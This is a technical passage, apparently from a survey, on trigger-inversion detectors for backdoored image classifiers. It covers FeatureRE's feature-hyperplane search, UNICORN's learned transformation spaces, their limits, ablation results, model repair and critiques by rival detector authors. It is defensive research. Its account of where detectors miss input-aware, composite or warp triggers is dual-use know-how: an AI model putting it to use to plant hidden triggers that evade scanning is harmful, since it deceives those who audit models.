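Ex-Ray checks a trigger after the search, but detectors with a learned generator mostly constrain the search itself, because an unconstrained generator may never come near the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues warn in the UNICORN paper that direct inversion produces general transformations that are not specific to the backdoor.

Tao and colleagues offer a useful way to compare the restrictions. Ideally, a trigger would count only if people still saw the same object in the picture. A program cannot check this, so they substitute a limit on distance:

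Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here g is the trigger, h maps an image into the space where the detector makes the comparison, Φ is a distance in that space, and β is the largest distance allowed. For a patch, h can leave the image as it is and Φ can count the changed pixels. For a filter, h can reduce the image to a summary of its style, such as the mean and spread of its colours or internal features. Even when a neural network represents g, the detector's designer still has to choose h, Φ and β.

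The detectors with learned generators combine this kind of limit with several others. Each limit excludes some transformations that would fool a clean model, but it can also exclude a real trigger if the attacker behaves unexpectedly.

| Design choice | What the detector requires | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Generator outputs the whole image | The generator can learn the trigger from the available images | The trigger follows a rule simple enough to learn from few examples |
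| Generator outputs a change to add | The change stays within a fixed limit | The real trigger makes a small change by the same measure |
| Closeness to the input | The triggered image resembles the original | The attacker wanted the trigger to be hard to notice |
| Size of the affected region | The mask covers few pixels, few internal features or a small part of another space | The trigger is compact in the space where the detector looks |
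| Consistency of internal features | The trigger produces similar activations in every image | All triggered images set off the backdoor through the same features |
| Invertibility | Converting an image to another space and back restores it | In some such space, the trigger is a fixed mask and pattern |
| Preservation of benign features | The features that identify clean images change little | The backdoor uses features that the ordinary task does not need |

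When a generator sees the image, whether it outputs a whole image or a change to add to the original mainly affects how strictly the detector can limit the change. Poursaeed and colleagues chose an added change because they could scale it down to meet the limit exactly. With a whole image, a detector usually adds a penalty to the loss, and the generator may exceed the limit if that makes the attack more successful.

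How close a triggered image is to the original also depends on how the difference is measured. Shifting a striped shirt slightly may escape notice, yet it swaps light and dark pixels, producing a large average pixel difference. A faint tint over the whole picture changes every pixel, but the average difference may be small. A detector that compares pixels therefore makes a different assumption from one that compares edges and textures, even though both assume a subtle trigger.

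The constraints on internal features are meant to handle triggers that look different in each picture. An input-aware trigger may have no consistent pixel pattern but still activate the same few features every time. FeatureRE relies on this consistency, together with a closeness constraint and a small mask over the internal features. UNICORN adds invertibility so it can search for a space in which the trigger is simple. BTI-DBF, a later detector, tries to preserve the benign features while changing the rest.

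The limits are also hard to set. FeatureRE gave more false alarms when Wang and colleagues loosened its limits, and missed more backdoors when they tightened them. Leaving a limit out can make a constraint useless. *BAN* (2024) points out that BTI-DBF puts no limit on the mask that marks benign features, so the search tends to mark every feature as benign and leaves none for the backdoor.

Weaker assumptions also give the search less guidance. *REFINE* (2025), which argues for a defence without trigger inversion, reports that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but that the trigger it recovered for a blended attack differed greatly from the real one. The paper attributes this to the lack of prior knowledge about the backdoor. Neural Cleanse builds such knowledge into its formula, which can describe a blend exactly, although the method still favours small masks.

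A "mechanism-agnostic" detector therefore still assumes that the trigger is subtle, compact in some space, or separate from the features of ordinary classes, but it does not assume a particular operation on the pixels, such as a patch or a filter. Its assumptions are weaker than assuming one operation, because several trigger mechanisms can satisfy them at once. They may also be harder for an attacker to break, since someone who only poisons the training data chooses the trigger's pixels directly but has much less control over the features the model learns from them. The triggers cut from a dog picture show that even this attacker has some influence over those features.

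## FeatureRE: one UNet tied to the model's internal features

An attacker wants a trigger to work on any image, so a backdoored model has to respond to the trigger in much the same way whatever the image shows. FeatureRE (Wang et al., 2022) therefore lets its UNet change each image differently but requires all the changed images to produce nearly the same values on a small set of the model's internal features.

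### The feature hyperplane

Suppose that a hidden layer has five features and that the trigger sets the last two to 6 and 4. A dog with the trigger might produce (2, 0, 1, 6, 4) and a lorry with the trigger (0, 3, 0, 6, 4). The first three values depend on the picture, and the last two do not. Wang and colleagues describe all the points that share those two values as a hyperplane:

H = {a : m·a = m·t}

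Here a is the list of feature values, m is a mask that marks the features the trigger controls, and t holds the values the trigger gives those features. The multiplication is done feature by feature. Strictly speaking, a hyperplane fixes a single weighted sum of the features, so fixing several features gives the intersection of several hyperplanes. Wang and colleagues also call the features the trigger controls orthogonal to the others, meaning that the picture's content can change without affecting those features or the model's output.

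To check this, they trained 18-layer ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with six attacks: a BadNets patch, a filter, WaNet's warp, SIG's stripes, input-aware patterns and a clean-label attack, which alters images with a GAN and leaves their labels correct. For each attack, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, to find the 3 per cent of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. They then plotted the images in three dimensions, with two axes showing the main directions in which clean images vary and the height showing the overall size of the selected activations. Most triggered images had a similar height and formed a flat layer, while the clean images did not.

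The plots are not strong enough evidence for the formula. The height combines many activations into one number, so different patterns such as (6, 4) and (4, 6) would appear at the same height. Wang and colleagues also selected the neurons for their role in the backdoor, so some separation was likely anyway. They did not draw the same plot for an ordinary class, whose most important features might also be fairly consistent.

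Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), measured two related properties on the same kind of classifier. For linearity, they added random noise to the inputs of the neurons that a backdoor uses and scored how well a straight line predicted the change in the neurons' outputs, with 1 being a perfect fit. For orthogonality, they measured the angle between the gradients for clean and triggered images, and treated about 70 degrees as orthogonal in a network of this complexity.

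| Model | Linearity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.47 | 42° |
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.99 | 79° |
| Blend | 1.00 | 73° |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.99 | 71° |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.77 | 72° |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.82 | 65° |
| Instagram filter | 0.82 | 62° |
| Composite | 0.68 | 43° |

Neither score directly measures whether triggered images share the same feature values. But the scores suggest that patches, blends and input-aware patterns are easier to separate from the ordinary task than warps and filters, two of the additional trigger types FeatureRE was meant to cover. A model with a composite backdoor, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features in one image, has almost the same angle as a clean model. FeatureRE had similar difficulty with the clean-label attack, missing two of ten backdoored models. Wang and colleagues suspect that this attack mixes the trigger's features with ordinary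 ones.

Research on newer models supports a looser version of the idea. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. The method computes a single direction for the backdoor by averaging the difference in activations between triggered images and their clean originals. Editing the model's activations or weights along this direction lowered the ASR. But an average shift can have a clear direction even when individual images end up far apart, so the result does not establish the fixed values that FeatureRE looks for. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes trigger inversion as limited by its assumption that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, which complex or adaptive triggers may violate.

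### The optimisation problem

FeatureRE splits the classifier into two parts. A runs from the image to the last convolutional layer, and B runs from there to the answer. For a candidate target class y, the search looks for a UNet F and a feature mask m that minimise

L(B((1 − m)·a + m·t), y)

where a = A(x) and t = mean(m·A(F(X)))

L is the cross-entropy loss, and x is an image from X, the set of available clean images. The first line applies the Neural Cleanse formula to internal features instead of pixels.

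Neural Cleanse adjusts its pattern freely, whereas FeatureRE must compute its pattern from images. F changes every clean image, A computes the features of the changed images, and t is the average of those features after masking. Wang and colleagues chose this because internal features, unlike pixels, have no fixed range, so a free search could pick values that no image would produce.

The search must also respect three limits:

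- **Image change:** ‖F(X) − X‖ ≤ 0.15. This is the mean squared difference between the original and changed images, after the usual rescaling of colours. On CIFAR-10 it allows a typical change (the root mean square) of about 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A filter that shifted every colour value by 30 would exceed it.
- **Feature spread:** std(m·A(F(X))) ≤ 0.25. The standard deviation measures how much the marked features vary between changed images, so this limit keeps the images close to the hyperplane.
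- **Mask size:** ‖m‖ ≤ 5 per cent of all the features. In the usual ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer outputs 512 channels of four by four values, so the mask can cover about 410 of 8,192.

In the five-feature example, suppose the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and three changed images give the marked features the values (6.0, 4.1), (6.2, 3.9) and (5.8, 4.0). Their averages are 6 and 4, so t is (0, 0, 0, 6, 4). The standard deviations are about 0.16 and 0.08, well within the limit. If a clean dog image has the features (2, 0, 1, 0.1, 0), FeatureRE replaces the last two to get (2, 0, 1, 6, 4) and runs B on the result.

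### How the search runs

The published algorithm takes each pair of source and target classes in turn. For each pair, it repeats these steps up to 400 times:

1. Take a batch of clean images from the source class and compute their features. Run the same images through F and compute t from the results.
2. Compute the classification loss. If the image change exceeds its limit, add a penalty proportional to the change, and do the same for the feature spread.
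3. Adjust the weights of F to reduce this total, keeping the mask fixed.
4. Compute the classification loss again with the new F. If the mask is too large, add a penalty proportional to its size. Adjust the mask to reduce this total, keeping F fixed.

The two updates alternate because each depends on the other. F has to give the marked features useful values, and the mask has to mark features that F can control consistently.

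A penalty applies only while its limit is exceeded, so the search does not reward shrinking a trigger that already meets the limits. Neural Cleanse instead looks for the smallest trigger it can find. Like Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE adjusts the weights on its penalties during the search. It relies on these penalties to enforce the limits because the final test checks only how often the trigger succeeds.

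After the last round, the detector inserts t into the features of the clean images. If B then assigns more than 80 per cent of the images to the target class, the detector reports the pair and flags the model. This threshold is the same for every class, so unlike a MAD score, it can still work when many classes are targets. FeatureRE detected nine of ten models with an all-to-all backdoor.

A model with 200 classes has 39,800 ordered pairs of classes to search. Wang and colleagues therefore use the scheduler from K-Arm, another detector. The scheduler repeatedly picks the most promising labels to work on instead of finishing every search.

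In a final step described in the appendix but not in the algorithm, FeatureRE uses Liu and colleagues' feature comparison, the basis of Ex-Ray, to separate planted triggers from patterns that also work on clean models. Wang and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the detector gives without this step, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from the hyperplane constraint alone.

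### What the 80 per cent threshold measures

To measure the success rate used in its verdict, FeatureRE keeps most of the clean image's features and splices in the marked ones. This rate differs from an ordinary ASR because the detector does not run the whole model on the generated images F(x). F affects the classification loss only through t, so FeatureRE does not check, either in training or in its verdict, whether the model misclassifies a generated image.

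In ResNet18, the effect of the splice is easy to work out. If the split comes after the last convolutional block, B only averages each channel over its positions and computes a weighted sum for each class. With a mask of zeros and ones, the score of class c is then

(sum of w·a over the unmarked features) + (sum of w·t over the marked features) + a constant

where w is the weight that class c gives to each feature. The second sum is the same for every image. FeatureRE therefore tests whether a fixed change to the class scores is large enough to outweigh the rest of the picture in more than 80 per cent of cases.

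This excludes many ordinary adversarial changes. A generator might fool a clean model by raising different features in each image, but those changes would partly cancel in the average and exceed the limit on spread. Because FeatureRE requires one pattern to work on all the images, a high success rate is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the same rate from a generator that can tailor its changes to each image.

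However, a clean model also has features that count strongly towards each class. Setting enough of the "airplane" features to high values would make it classify almost any picture as an airplane. This would cause false alarms if F did not have to produce those values consistently through limited changes to real photographs. The limit on image change therefore helps prevent false alarms, besides making the trigger hard to notice.

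The verdict can be wrong in two ways. First, the spliced pattern may fool the model even though the generated images don't, because F can also alter features outside the mask, and the splice omits those changes, some of which may favour the original class. Second, a real trigger may work through many features that each contribute a little. The generated images could then fool the model while the spliced pattern fails, because a mask limited to 5 per cent of the features might not contain enough of them.

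A defender who needs a working trigger, for example to convince a supplier, should therefore also run the full model on generated images that the search did not use. Wang and colleagues visually compared recovered triggers with real ones on models with filter, blend and stripe backdoors, and described the two as close in feature space. This is evidence that the method can find the backdoor's features, but F need not reproduce the attacker's change to the pixels.

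### How the layer, data and limits affect accuracy

FeatureRE classified 93 per cent of models correctly on average in the main tests. Wang and colleagues then varied its settings on CIFAR-10. They first moved the split between A and B to earlier layers and measured detection accuracy for four attacks:

| Attack | 9th layer | 11th layer | 13th layer | 15th layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
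| Patch | 88% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Filter | 88% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Warp | 85% | 88% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 86.5% | 87.75% | 89.5% | 94% | 94.75% |

Later layers work better, though the last two perform almost equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers separating features more cleanly. They also argue that once the trigger's features are separate in one layer, they remain so in every later one, and that a model without this separation must lose clean accuracy or ASR. These arguments favor using the last layer, but their own test with an informed attacker shows that the separation can weaken while most triggered images are still classified as the attacker intended.

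The FeatureRE paper tested between 1 and 100 clean images per class on input-aware backdoors. Detection accuracy hardly changed above ten images but fell considerably below ten, probably because the search overfitted to the few images it had. The UNet's many weights are less of a problem here than they would be if the detector judged each generated image, because the UNet can influence the verdict only through one average pattern.

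They also tested each of the three limits on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, again with the input-aware attack:

| Limit | Setting | Missed backdoors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image change | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| Image change | 0.15 (default) | 1 | 1 |
| Image change | 0.35 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature spread | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |
| Feature spread | 0.25 (default) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature spread | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
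| Mask size | 3% | 3 | 0 |
| Mask size | 5% (default) | 1 | 1 |
| Mask size | 10% | 1 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues call the detector insensitive to these settings because accuracy stays between 90 and 95 per cent, but the kind of error changes. When the limit on image change was raised from 0.05 to 0.35, which increases the typical change from about 11 to 30 brightness levels, the detector caught both backdoors it had missed but raised false alarms on three of the 20 clean models. Someone who scans mostly clean models might prefer the lower limit.

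With 20 models of each kind, many of these differences reflect the result for a single model. The best setting may also depend on the attack. Input-aware triggers can leave much of the image unchanged, but a strong filter changes nearly every pixel and may need a looser limit. None of the tests removes a limit or replaces the UNet with a simpler generator, so they do not show how much each part of the design contributes.

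### Repairing the model

The mask also marks which features to disable. Wang and colleagues repair a model by reversing the sign of every marked feature:

Flip(a)ᵢ = −aᵢ if feature i is in the mask, and aᵢ otherwise

The repaired model computes B(Flip(A(x))) for every input, without retraining or detecting which inputs carry the trigger. In the earlier example, the triggered dog (2, 0, 1, 6, 4) becomes (2, 0, 1, −6, −4), so the features that favoured the target class now count against it. The clean dog (2, 0, 1, 0.1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1, −0.1, 0), which is almost unchanged. The repair does little harm if the marked features are close to zero in clean images.

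FeatureRE's repair cut the average ASR from 96.76 to 0.26 per cent across five combinations of dataset and attack, which covered warps, a filter and input-aware patterns. Average clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points. With the same ten clean images per class, NAD and I-BAU, which repair a model by retraining it, left average ASRs of 40.14 and 7.29 per cent. FeatureRE's repair was slightly less effective on three further attacks, leaving an ASR of 1.15 per cent for the all-to-all attack, 1.22 per cent for stripes and 2.62 per cent for the clean-label attack.

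The size of the mask matters more for repair than for detection. On CIFAR-10 models with a warp backdoor, flipping 1 per cent of the features left the attack success rate at 57.75 per cent, but flipping 2 per cent reduced it to 0.50 per cent. Flipping 7 per cent lowered clean accuracy to 90.08 per cent, from 91.79 per cent at the default of 5 per cent. For this attack, the backdoor seems to depend on a small share of the layer's features.

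These results support the hyperplane idea better than the plots do, because Wang and colleagues found the features without seeing the attacker's trigger, and disabling them stopped that trigger from working. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that ordinary classification depends little on these features, although the loss could be concentrated in one class. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 0.2 points overall could mean a loss of 2 points in the target class alone.

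The repair tests used only the attacker's original triggers, so they do not rule out another trigger that reaches the target class through different features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimates a backdoor's direction in feature space from the average shift a known trigger causes, and describes this direction as specific to the model and the trigger. A defender who flips one set of features should therefore scan the repaired model again before using it.

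## UNICORN: two UNets that search for the space of the trigger

FeatureRE looks for a fixed pattern in the internal features of the model under test, whereas UNICORN looks for one in the input. In UNICORN, Wang and colleagues assume that every trigger, even a filter or a warp, becomes a fixed mask and pattern once the image is suitably converted, and they train two UNets to find that conversion.

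### A fixed pattern in a converted image

UNICORN's definition of a triggered image is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts an image from pixels into another set of numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts it back, so a clean image x must satisfy φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. The mask m and pattern t work as in Neural Cleanse, but on the converted values. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as that of Neural Cleanse.

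Suppose each pixel has two colour channels, a and b, with values between 0 and 1, and φ maps them to their sum and difference, (a + b, a − b). The trigger keeps the sum and sets the difference to 0.2.

| Original pixel | Sum and difference | With the trigger | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.0) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |

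The same pattern lowers a by 0.1 in one pixel and raises it by 0.1 in the other. In channel b, the values 0.2 and 0.3 swap. The Neural Cleanse formula cannot produce this swap, because it can bring two values closer together but cannot reverse their order.

### How the four kinds of trigger fit

Wang and colleagues sort the eight attacks in their tests into four spaces, according to where the attacker makes the change.

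| Space | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Patch, blend, SIG's stripes |
| Signal | Instagram's 1977, Kelvin and Moon filters |
| Feature | WaNet's warp |
| Numerical | BppAttack's colour quantisation |

UNICORN specifies φ only for the pixel space, where it leaves the image unchanged, but we can construct φ for several other triggers. For a black-and-white filter such as Gotham, φ can convert each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour differences. The trigger then sets both differences to constants that produce the bluish undertone. For quantisation, φ can split each value into the nearest multiple of 8 and a remainder, so 173 becomes 176 and −3. The trigger then sets the remainder to zero, although this does not reproduce the dithering.

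The pixel-space formula cannot exactly reproduce SIG's stripes. It moves values towards t, and moves distant values further than near ones, so it cannot add 20 to every value. Setting φ(v) = 2^(−v/20), with a mask of 0.5 and a pattern of 0, makes this possible. A pixel of 100 becomes 1/32, the mask halves this to 1/64, and converting back gives 120. Likewise, a pixel of 200 becomes 220. Columns that the stripes darken need the opposite sign in the exponent.

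### The loss, term by term

The defender does not know φ, so UNICORN uses one UNet, P, in place of φ and a second UNet of the same design, Q, in place of φ⁻¹. The triggered image is then

x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·t)

For each candidate target class y, the search adjusts the weights of P and Q, the mask, the pattern and a second mask m′ over the model's internal features. It adjusts them all together to reduce

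L(f(x′), y) + w₁·‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂·‖m‖ − w₃·SSIM(x′, x) + w₄·L_dis

L(f(x′), y) is the usual classification loss. Unlike FeatureRE, UNICORN runs the whole model f on the generated image, so a low loss means the model classifies the image itself as y.

The invertibility term, ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖, is small when Q can restore a clean image from P's output. Without this term, P and Q could turn a cat into an airplane even with an empty mask. The limit on this error is 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a typical error of about 25 brightness levels out of 255 if the limit applies to the mean squared difference, or fewer than three if it applies to the mean absolute difference.

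The mask may cover at most 10 per cent of the converted values. This limit applies Neural Cleanse's assumption that a trigger is compact to a space that the detector learns.

SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and detail of two images in small windows and equals 1 when the images are identical. UNICORN requires a score above 0.85 to keep the trigger subtle. When Wang and colleagues removed this limit, the main contents of the generated images became hard to recognise.

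The last term, L_dis, enforces what they call disentanglement, meaning that the features activated by the trigger should decide the answer whatever else the picture contains. The search splits the model at the last convolutional layer into h, which computes the features, and g, which turns them into an answer:

L_dis = L(g(m′·h(x′) + (1 − m′)·h(z)), y) + ‖m′‖

Here z is a clean image other than x. In the five-feature example from the discussion of FeatureRE, a triggered dog has the features (2, 0, 1, 6, 4), and m′ marks the last two. If z is a lorry with the features (0, 3, 0, 0.1, 0), the combined features are (0, 3, 0, 6, 4), and g should still assign them to the target class. The loss on this combination must stay below 0.5, which corresponds to a target-class probability above about 61 per cent. By default, m′ may mark up to 10 per cent of the features, twice FeatureRE's share.

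FeatureRE averages the marked features over many images and limits how much they vary. UNICORN takes these features from one triggered image at a time and does not directly penalise variation. Two images could therefore activate the backdoor with different feature values, as long as each image's values also work on other images.

Wang and colleagues checked the idea on a ResNet18 model with a patch backdoor. They kept the features most sensitive to the trigger, replaced the rest with those of 100 randomly chosen clean images, and still measured an ASR of 95.32 per cent. They do not report the same check for a filter or a warp, where it would matter more. They also considered another known sign of a backdoor, shortcuts between early and late layers, but the search would have to extract these at every step. Extraction took 373 seconds per model, compared with 0.36 seconds for the disentanglement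 loss.

As in FeatureRE, each penalty applies only while the search breaks its limit. Its weight then jumps from zero to a fixed value.

| Quantity | Limit | Weight when the search breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error in restoring a clean image | Below 0.01 | 200 |
| Mask size | Below 10% | 10 |
| SSIM | Above 0.85 | 10 |
| Disentanglement loss | Below 0.5 | 1 |

An error just above 0.01 therefore adds about 2 to the loss. For comparison, a ten-class model that gives every class the same probability has a classification loss of 2.3. Jumps this large could make the search unstable, especially with so many parts changing at once. Wang and colleagues plot the terms for one model with a filter backdoor and describe them as falling smoothly.

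### Whether the definition covers a warp

Wang and colleagues say their definition can represent triggers in all four spaces, but they do not construct a φ that turns a warp into a fixed mask and pattern. A simple check, not in their paper, suggests that no such φ exists if the mask contains only zeros and ones and φ and φ⁻¹ are exact inverses.

Under those conditions, applying a trigger twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the first application already sets the marked values to t. In the two-channel example, (0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.3), whose difference is 0.2, so applying the trigger again changes nothing. Patches, conversion to grey and quantisation all behave this way.

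Applying a warp twice generally gives a different image from applying it once, because the second application displaces the image again. For example, a half-pixel shift averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour. If a row begins 100, 200, 0, the first pixel becomes 150 after one application and 125 after two, and no choice of φ can remove this difference.

The definition covers more triggers when mask values can fall between 0 and 1. The stripe example used a mask of 0.5, and applying that trigger twice adds 40 instead of 20. The check therefore does not rule out a warp with a fractional mask, though it is unclear which φ would produce one.

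UNICORN nevertheless finds working triggers for WaNet, possibly because P and Q do not have to be exact inverses. Q only has to restore clean images from P's unmodified output. Inserting the pattern may give Q values that P never produces from a clean image, and the invertibility term does not restrict what Q does with those values. For instance, P could keep one corner of its output the same for every clean image. Inserting the pattern would change that corner, and Q could learn to return the original image when the corner has its usual value and a warped image otherwise. The warp would then be stored in Q's weights, and the pattern would only activate it.

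The same mechanism could explain how UNICORN reconstructs triggers that seem too large for its mask. In the conversions above, a black-and-white filter changes two thirds of the values, and quantisation changes half. A blend with a = 0.2 has a mask of 20 per cent in pixel space. All three exceed the 10 per cent limit unless P finds a more compact representation or Q makes most of the change.

One of UNICORN's experiments gives some indirect evidence about how it handles warps. Wang and colleagues compared the internal features produced by the reconstructed trigger with those produced by the real one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features are proportional. For the warp, the similarity was 0.80 at the default limit on invertibility, 0.81 when they halved the limit, and 0.74 when they made it ten times looser. If UNICORN handled warps mainly by restoring clean images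 inaccurately, a tighter limit should have lowered the similarity. Q's freedom after the detector inserts the pattern is therefore the more likely explanation.

If so, UNICORN can represent almost any trigger that Q can learn, which is useful for a mechanism-agnostic detector. But finding a working trigger is then not evidence that UNICORN has found a space in which the attacker's trigger is simple. It also means the definition excludes very little, so the detector depends on SSIM and disentanglement to rule out ordinary adversarial changes.

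### How often the reconstructed triggers work

Wang and colleagues tested the eight attacks on nine model architectures. They trained eight of the architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which gives 88 backdoored models in all. Each attack had one target class, and the real triggers all had an ASR above 95 per cent. The inverted ASR was as follows:

| Trigger | Average inverted ASR | Lowest result |
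|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.7% | 92.5% |
| Blend | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 95.7% | 85.5% |
| Three filters | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| Quantisation (BppAttack) | 93.9% | 82.3% |

The paper's overall figure of 95.60 per cent gives the four spaces equal weight. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* repeated the figure in 2026 without a new test.

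The best evidence that UNICORN is mechanism-agnostic is that its average inverted ASR differs little between kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, it was above 99 per cent for patch, warp and quantisation triggers, while Neural Cleanse's was 92.40 per cent for the patch, 61.90 per cent for the warp and 55.83 per cent for quantisation.

Results varied more between architectures. For the warp, they ranged from 84.45 per cent on Wide-ResNet34 to 100 per cent on DenseNet121. UNICORN flags a model if the inverted ASR for any class exceeds 90 per cent, and five of the 88 results fall below that. The detector would miss those five backdoors unless another class exceeded the threshold. In a smaller test that included clean models, UNICORN's detection accuracy was between 92.5 and 97.5 per cent.

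For a patch backdoor on ImageNet, UNICORN recovered a yellow mark in the upper right corner, where the real yellow patch was. For filter, warp and quantisation backdoors, it recovered changes that covered the whole image but were not identical to the real triggers. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the backdoors also respond to changes that only resemble the trigger.

The feature similarities help to distinguish the attacker's trigger from an unrelated one that also works. On an EfficientNetB0 model trained on CIFAR-10, they were 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for the warp, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for quantisation. On the same architecture, the inverted ASR was 95.89 per cent for quantisation and 85.93 per cent for the warp. The inverted quantisation trigger therefore worked more often than the inverted warp, even though its features were less similar to those of the real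 trigger. This makes the inverted ASR alone a poor measure of how well a detector has recovered the attacker's trigger.

### What the disentanglement and mask limits contribute

Wang and colleagues report that removing the disentanglement term reduced the average inverted ASR across the eight attacks on EfficientNetB0 from 94.25 to 64.56 per cent, although the eight separate results without the term average 65.0 per cent. The inverted ASR fell from 85.93 to 58.82 per cent for the warp attack and from 98.95 to 68.08 per cent for the patch attack.

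Without the disentanglement term, the search has one restriction fewer but finds worse triggers, probably because the two UNets overfit the 100 images used in the search. The term combines the trigger's features with those of other images, so it favors triggers that do not depend on a particular image. Without it, the two UNets did worse on a patch than the simple Neural Cleanse formula did on ResNet18. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it suggests that a flexible generator can be a disadvantage unless something guides it.

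The term is not enough by itself either. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tested the combination on the 1977 filter, the inverted ASR rose only from 63.63 to 70.35 per cent. A pixel mask and pattern still could not express the filter well.

The limit on mask size also matters. This table gives the feature similarity between the reconstructed and real triggers as the limit increases:

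| Trigger | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% (default) | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Patch, 6 × 6 pixels | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Patch, 9 × 9 pixels | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1977 filter | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Warp | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Quantisation | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

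A limit of 10 per cent works best for every trigger except the largest patch. The smallest patch covers less than 1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, so a 1 per cent mask would be large enough in the pixel space, yet the similarity at that limit was only 0.46. The search seems to need a limit larger than the trigger itself, or the conversion that P learns may spread a small patch over more values.

A defender cannot tune the limit this way, because measuring the similarity requires the real trigger. The experiment also does not show how the limit affects false alarms. With a 20 per cent mask, the reconstructed triggers might look less like the attacker's but fool the model more often, for clean classes as well as the true target.

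The disentanglement limit had a comparable effect. For the patch, the similarity was 0.87 with a limit of 1.0 and 0.62 with a limit of 5.0. The SSIM threshold mattered less, and similarities ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.95.

### Encoders that have no classes

Many classifiers start from an encoder, a network trained on unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of features. A developer then trains a small classifier on those features. If the encoder has a backdoor, the classifier inherits it. A class scan cannot examine the encoder directly, because the encoder has no classes.

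Wang and colleagues replaced the classification loss with a comparison of features. They took one reference image of the suspected target class and searched for a trigger that made other images produce similar features. They tested this on CIFAR-10 encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, an attack that uses a white square as its trigger. They then used the encoders to train classifiers for another image dataset, STL10, and measured how well the triggers transferred.

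| Target class | ASR of the real trigger | Inverted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |
| Average | 97.87% | 97.01% |

UNICORN found triggers that worked almost as well as the attacker's, without access to the final classifier. But the only trigger in the attack was a patch, which a mechanism-specific detector can also represent, so the experiment does not test the search for other spaces. The reference images also came from the attacker's three target classes, whereas a defender would have to guess which classes might matter in later uses of the encoder and supply an image of each.

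### Objections from the developers of rival detectors

Li and colleagues, who developed the detector CEPA, object that UNICORN needs two UNets for each possible target class before inversion can begin. They write that the defender must either already have suitable UNets or train them on unpoisoned data. If the UNets were trained on the model's own training set, UNICORN would not suit a defender who receives only the finished model.

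The published equations do not support this description. The search minimises its loss over the weights of P and Q together with the masks and the pattern, so it trains the UNets during inversion. Both UNICORN and CEPA need clean images, and UNICORN uses ten per class, as many as Li and colleagues allow CEPA. Ten per class seem to be enough for CIFAR-10, since raising the number to 50 hardly changed the feature similarity for any of the four triggers tested. With only two per class, the similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for the patch and from 0.69 to 0.56 for quantisation.

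Their concern about computation is better founded. Scanning ten classes requires training 20 UNets, and scanning all 90 source and target pairs for a one-to-one backdoor would require training 180. On CIFAR-10, UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues suggest using the K-Arm scheduler, as FeatureRE does.

Li and colleagues also criticise the limit on mask size and note that CEPA detects a faint chessboard pattern that covers the whole image. However, UNICORN's limit applies to the converted values, and it too reconstructed working triggers that cover the whole image, including blends and stripes. The difference in poisoning rates is more serious, because a backdoor may be easier to find when the model has seen more triggered examples. Most attacks in CEPA's tests poisoned 1.8 per cent of the training data. Most in UNICORN's poisoned 5 per cent, and its results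 do not include a lower rate.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, argue that both FeatureRE and UNICORN must assume a mask and a pattern, and that this assumption can be inaccurate even in a feature space. They tested the two detectors on an input-aware attack, which is not among UNICORN's eight, and plotted the features of the reconstructed and real triggered images in two dimensions. The reconstructed images lay far from the real ones. Such plots can distort distances, and the reconstructed triggers may still have fooled the model. But an attack that makes a new pattern for each image is hard for a detector that inserts the same pattern every time, because Q would have to supply all the variation.

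## BTI-DBF: a generator trained without guessing the target class

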